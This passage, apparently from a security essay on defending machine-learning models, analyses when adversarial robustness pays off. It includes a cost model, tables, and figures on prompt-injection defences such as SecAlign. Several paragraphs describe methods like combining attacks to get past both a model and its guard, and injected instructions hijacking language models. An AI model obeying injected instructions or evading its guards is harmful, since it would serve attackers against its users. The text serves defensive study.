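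A second model trained to reject bad inputs may also be vulnerable to attack, possibly by the same input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers optimised one attack against a model and another against its guard, then combined them to get past both. *Landseer* (2026) warns more generally that the effects of combining machine-learning defences are hard to predict.

Public review is also riskier for machine-learning models. Many security engineers want designs published so that outsiders can find the flaws, and they expect a good design to stay secure once it is public. But publishing a model's parameters allows white-box attacks, which are still the most efficient way to find adversarial examples. Magika's publication helped the researchers find its weakness, and it would have helped criminals in the same way.

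Patching is slower because other code depends on the details of a model's outputs. Suppose a car brakes when its detector is at least 80 per cent confident that it sees a stop sign. If a retrained detector recognises the same signs with 75 per cent confidence, the car will no longer brake for them unless the rule changes too. Evtimov and colleagues saw products that kept an old model running beside its replacement until the new one had processed enough data, so the old model's flaws remained in those products in the meantime.

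A new version may also be easier to attack than the one it replaces. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the success rate of the same attacks fell from 5.76 per cent on Opus 4.8 to 2.72 per cent on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19 per cent after a minor update. A company that tested Fable 5 only before the update would have underestimated the success rate after it.

Evtimov and colleagues suggest leaving the main model alone and surrounding it with defences that engineers can replace quickly. Companies that rent a model over the internet have little choice but to do the same. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews 50 defences for such services and finds that customers and application developers can install only 20 themselves. The provider has to build the other 30 into the model or the software that runs it.

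### When a robust model pays

Raff and colleagues offer a simple cost model for deciding whether to make a model robust. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error caused by an attacker costs c_a. The expected costs per input are:

ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

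The first line assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The second assumes that the robust model is no more likely to err on an attacked input than on any other. Setting the two costs equal and solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = c_a p A / [c_n(1 − p) + c_a p].

The paper's simplified equation is missing a z, but its result for when both kinds of error cost the same, z = pA, is correct. If the standard model's accuracy (A) is 95 per cent and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs (p), the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy (z), so it must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. Few robust models are that accurate, which is largely why Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building one.

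The advice depends heavily on assuming equal costs. The table gives the largest tolerable loss, in percentage points, for an ordinary model with 95 per cent accuracy.

| Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error | 1 input in 10,000 is an attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 times | 0.9 | 8.6 | 48 |

The figure of 48 points means that a model with 47 per cent accuracy would be as good as one with 95 per cent. It is so large because attacks do most of the damage. In 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model makes 495 ordinary errors and 100 attacks succeed against it. If each attack does as much damage as 100 ordinary errors, the attacks do about 20 times as much damage as the ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank loan. The bank may recover money it lent by mistake, but money lent to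 a fraudster will have been moved abroad.

The formula overrates robust models, because real ones still fail under attack. In the tests by Eykholt and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93.07 to 82.60 per cent and raised accuracy under the attack that used the model's parameters from 2.25 to 51.59 per cent. If a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal harm, the formula favours the trained model once attacks exceed 11 per cent of inputs. Using the measured accuracy under attack raises that threshold to 17.5 per cent. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (2021), Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues found a threshold of about 17 per cent for an older network. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the 17.5 per cent threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent.

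Another assumption is that p stays the same whatever the defender does. Samsinger and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which attackers act only when they benefit from it, so a weak model may attract more of them. They concluded that the largest share of inputs an attacker can control might matter most in practice.

Raff and colleagues recommend estimating p by carefully checking randomly chosen predictions. If an operator checks 300 and finds no attacks, p is probably below 1 per cent, because at a rate of 1 per cent, a sample that size would contain no attacks only about 5 per cent of the time. This works only if the checkers can recognise an attack.

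Training costs money as well. With equal error costs, robust training pays only if each error costs more than

D / (pA − z),

where D is the extra training cost per prediction. Suppose p is 1 per cent, A is 95 per cent and z is half a percentage point. If robust training costs an extra $100,000 and the model makes 10 million predictions, D is one cent and each error must cost more than $2.22. Raff and colleagues think that robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, though the multiple depends on how many steps the simulated attack takes.

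Defences that stop a language model from obeying injected instructions can also make it ignore text that it needs for its task. A model translating a document, for example, should translate the sentence "send me the report" rather than obey it or leave it out. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 combinations of models, settings and defences on tasks where an injected instruction also had to appear in, or affect, the correct answer. Without a defence, the model Llama 3.3 70B obeyed 52.2 per cent of the instructions and ignored 3.5 per cent. With a defence called SecAlign, it obeyed 0.7 per cent and ignored 29.0 per cent.

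For every 100 texts with an embedded instruction, SecAlign therefore prevented about 52 hijackings and caused the model to ignore about 26 more passages. On these figures, it is worth using if a hijacking does more than half as much harm as an ignored passage. That is easily true for an agent that can spend money, but it might not be for a program that only translates contracts.

### Where the sceptics recommend robust models

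Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other lucrative targets, and for companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also recommend them for products that attackers can take home. Researchers found that the antivirus program Cylance contained a list meant to prevent false alarms, and that adding strings from this list to malicious files made the program treat them as harmless. Raff and colleagues call robust methods one of the only viable remedies in that case.

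The risk of model theft is another reason to make models robust. The face-recognition company Clearview AI left its source code and credentials exposed on a misconfigured server. Anyone who found them could have downloaded the model and prepared attacks on police forces that used it. This is consistent with the redundancy argument, because such a thief would know the model but would not control the police's computers.

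Raff and colleagues rate attacks by someone who knows everything about the model as impractical against the average company, since that person probably has easier options. Such attacks seem more practical than that against companies that use published models, as Gmail did. Raff and colleagues also expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route as companies improve their ordinary security, so they want long-term plans to include robustness.

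### Defences by attacker position

| Attacker's position | Conventional control | What it leaves open | What a robust model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, such as a sticker on a sign | Map of known signs, second kind of sensor | New or temporary signs | Resistance to the changes covered in training, and often the main defence |
| Sensor, such as a scratch on the lens | Inspection, shielding, locked housing | Damage that looks like wear | Good protection if optics or electronics limit the changes |
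| Channel, such as a device on the cable | Authenticated link | Tampering inside the camera, unprotected parts of the frame | Help against small changes, none against a replaced picture |
| Memory | Error correction, separate memory for each customer | Multiple bit flips | Nothing if it resists only changed inputs, some protection if it tolerates changed weights |
| Host computer | Access control, restrictions on programs and model files | Insiders and unknown flaws | Nothing if the attacker can write the output, some protection if something else checks for replacement |
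| Untrusted text | Least privilege, permission checks outside the model | Harmful choices among permitted actions | Fewer successful injections, and the main defence if the model's judgement is the product |

Some conventional host security controls are now designed specifically for models, because a model file can contain code that runs when someone loads it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a program that limits what a model file can do to the computer at each stage of loading and use. In a scan of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, it flagged 23 that the researchers confirmed as malicious. A model that passes such a check may still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, such as a sticker that fools a detector.

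The model view can mislead a carmaker worried about devices on its camera cables. Adversarial training will raise the detector's robust accuracy, which will look like progress, but such a device can still replace the whole picture.

The systems view can mislead an insurer that uses a model to approve medical claims. An audit may find every connection encrypted and the server fully patched, but the dishonest doctor in the earlier example can still submit altered images with only a valid account. To stop him, the insurer needs a model that resists such images, or a person who examines some of the patients.
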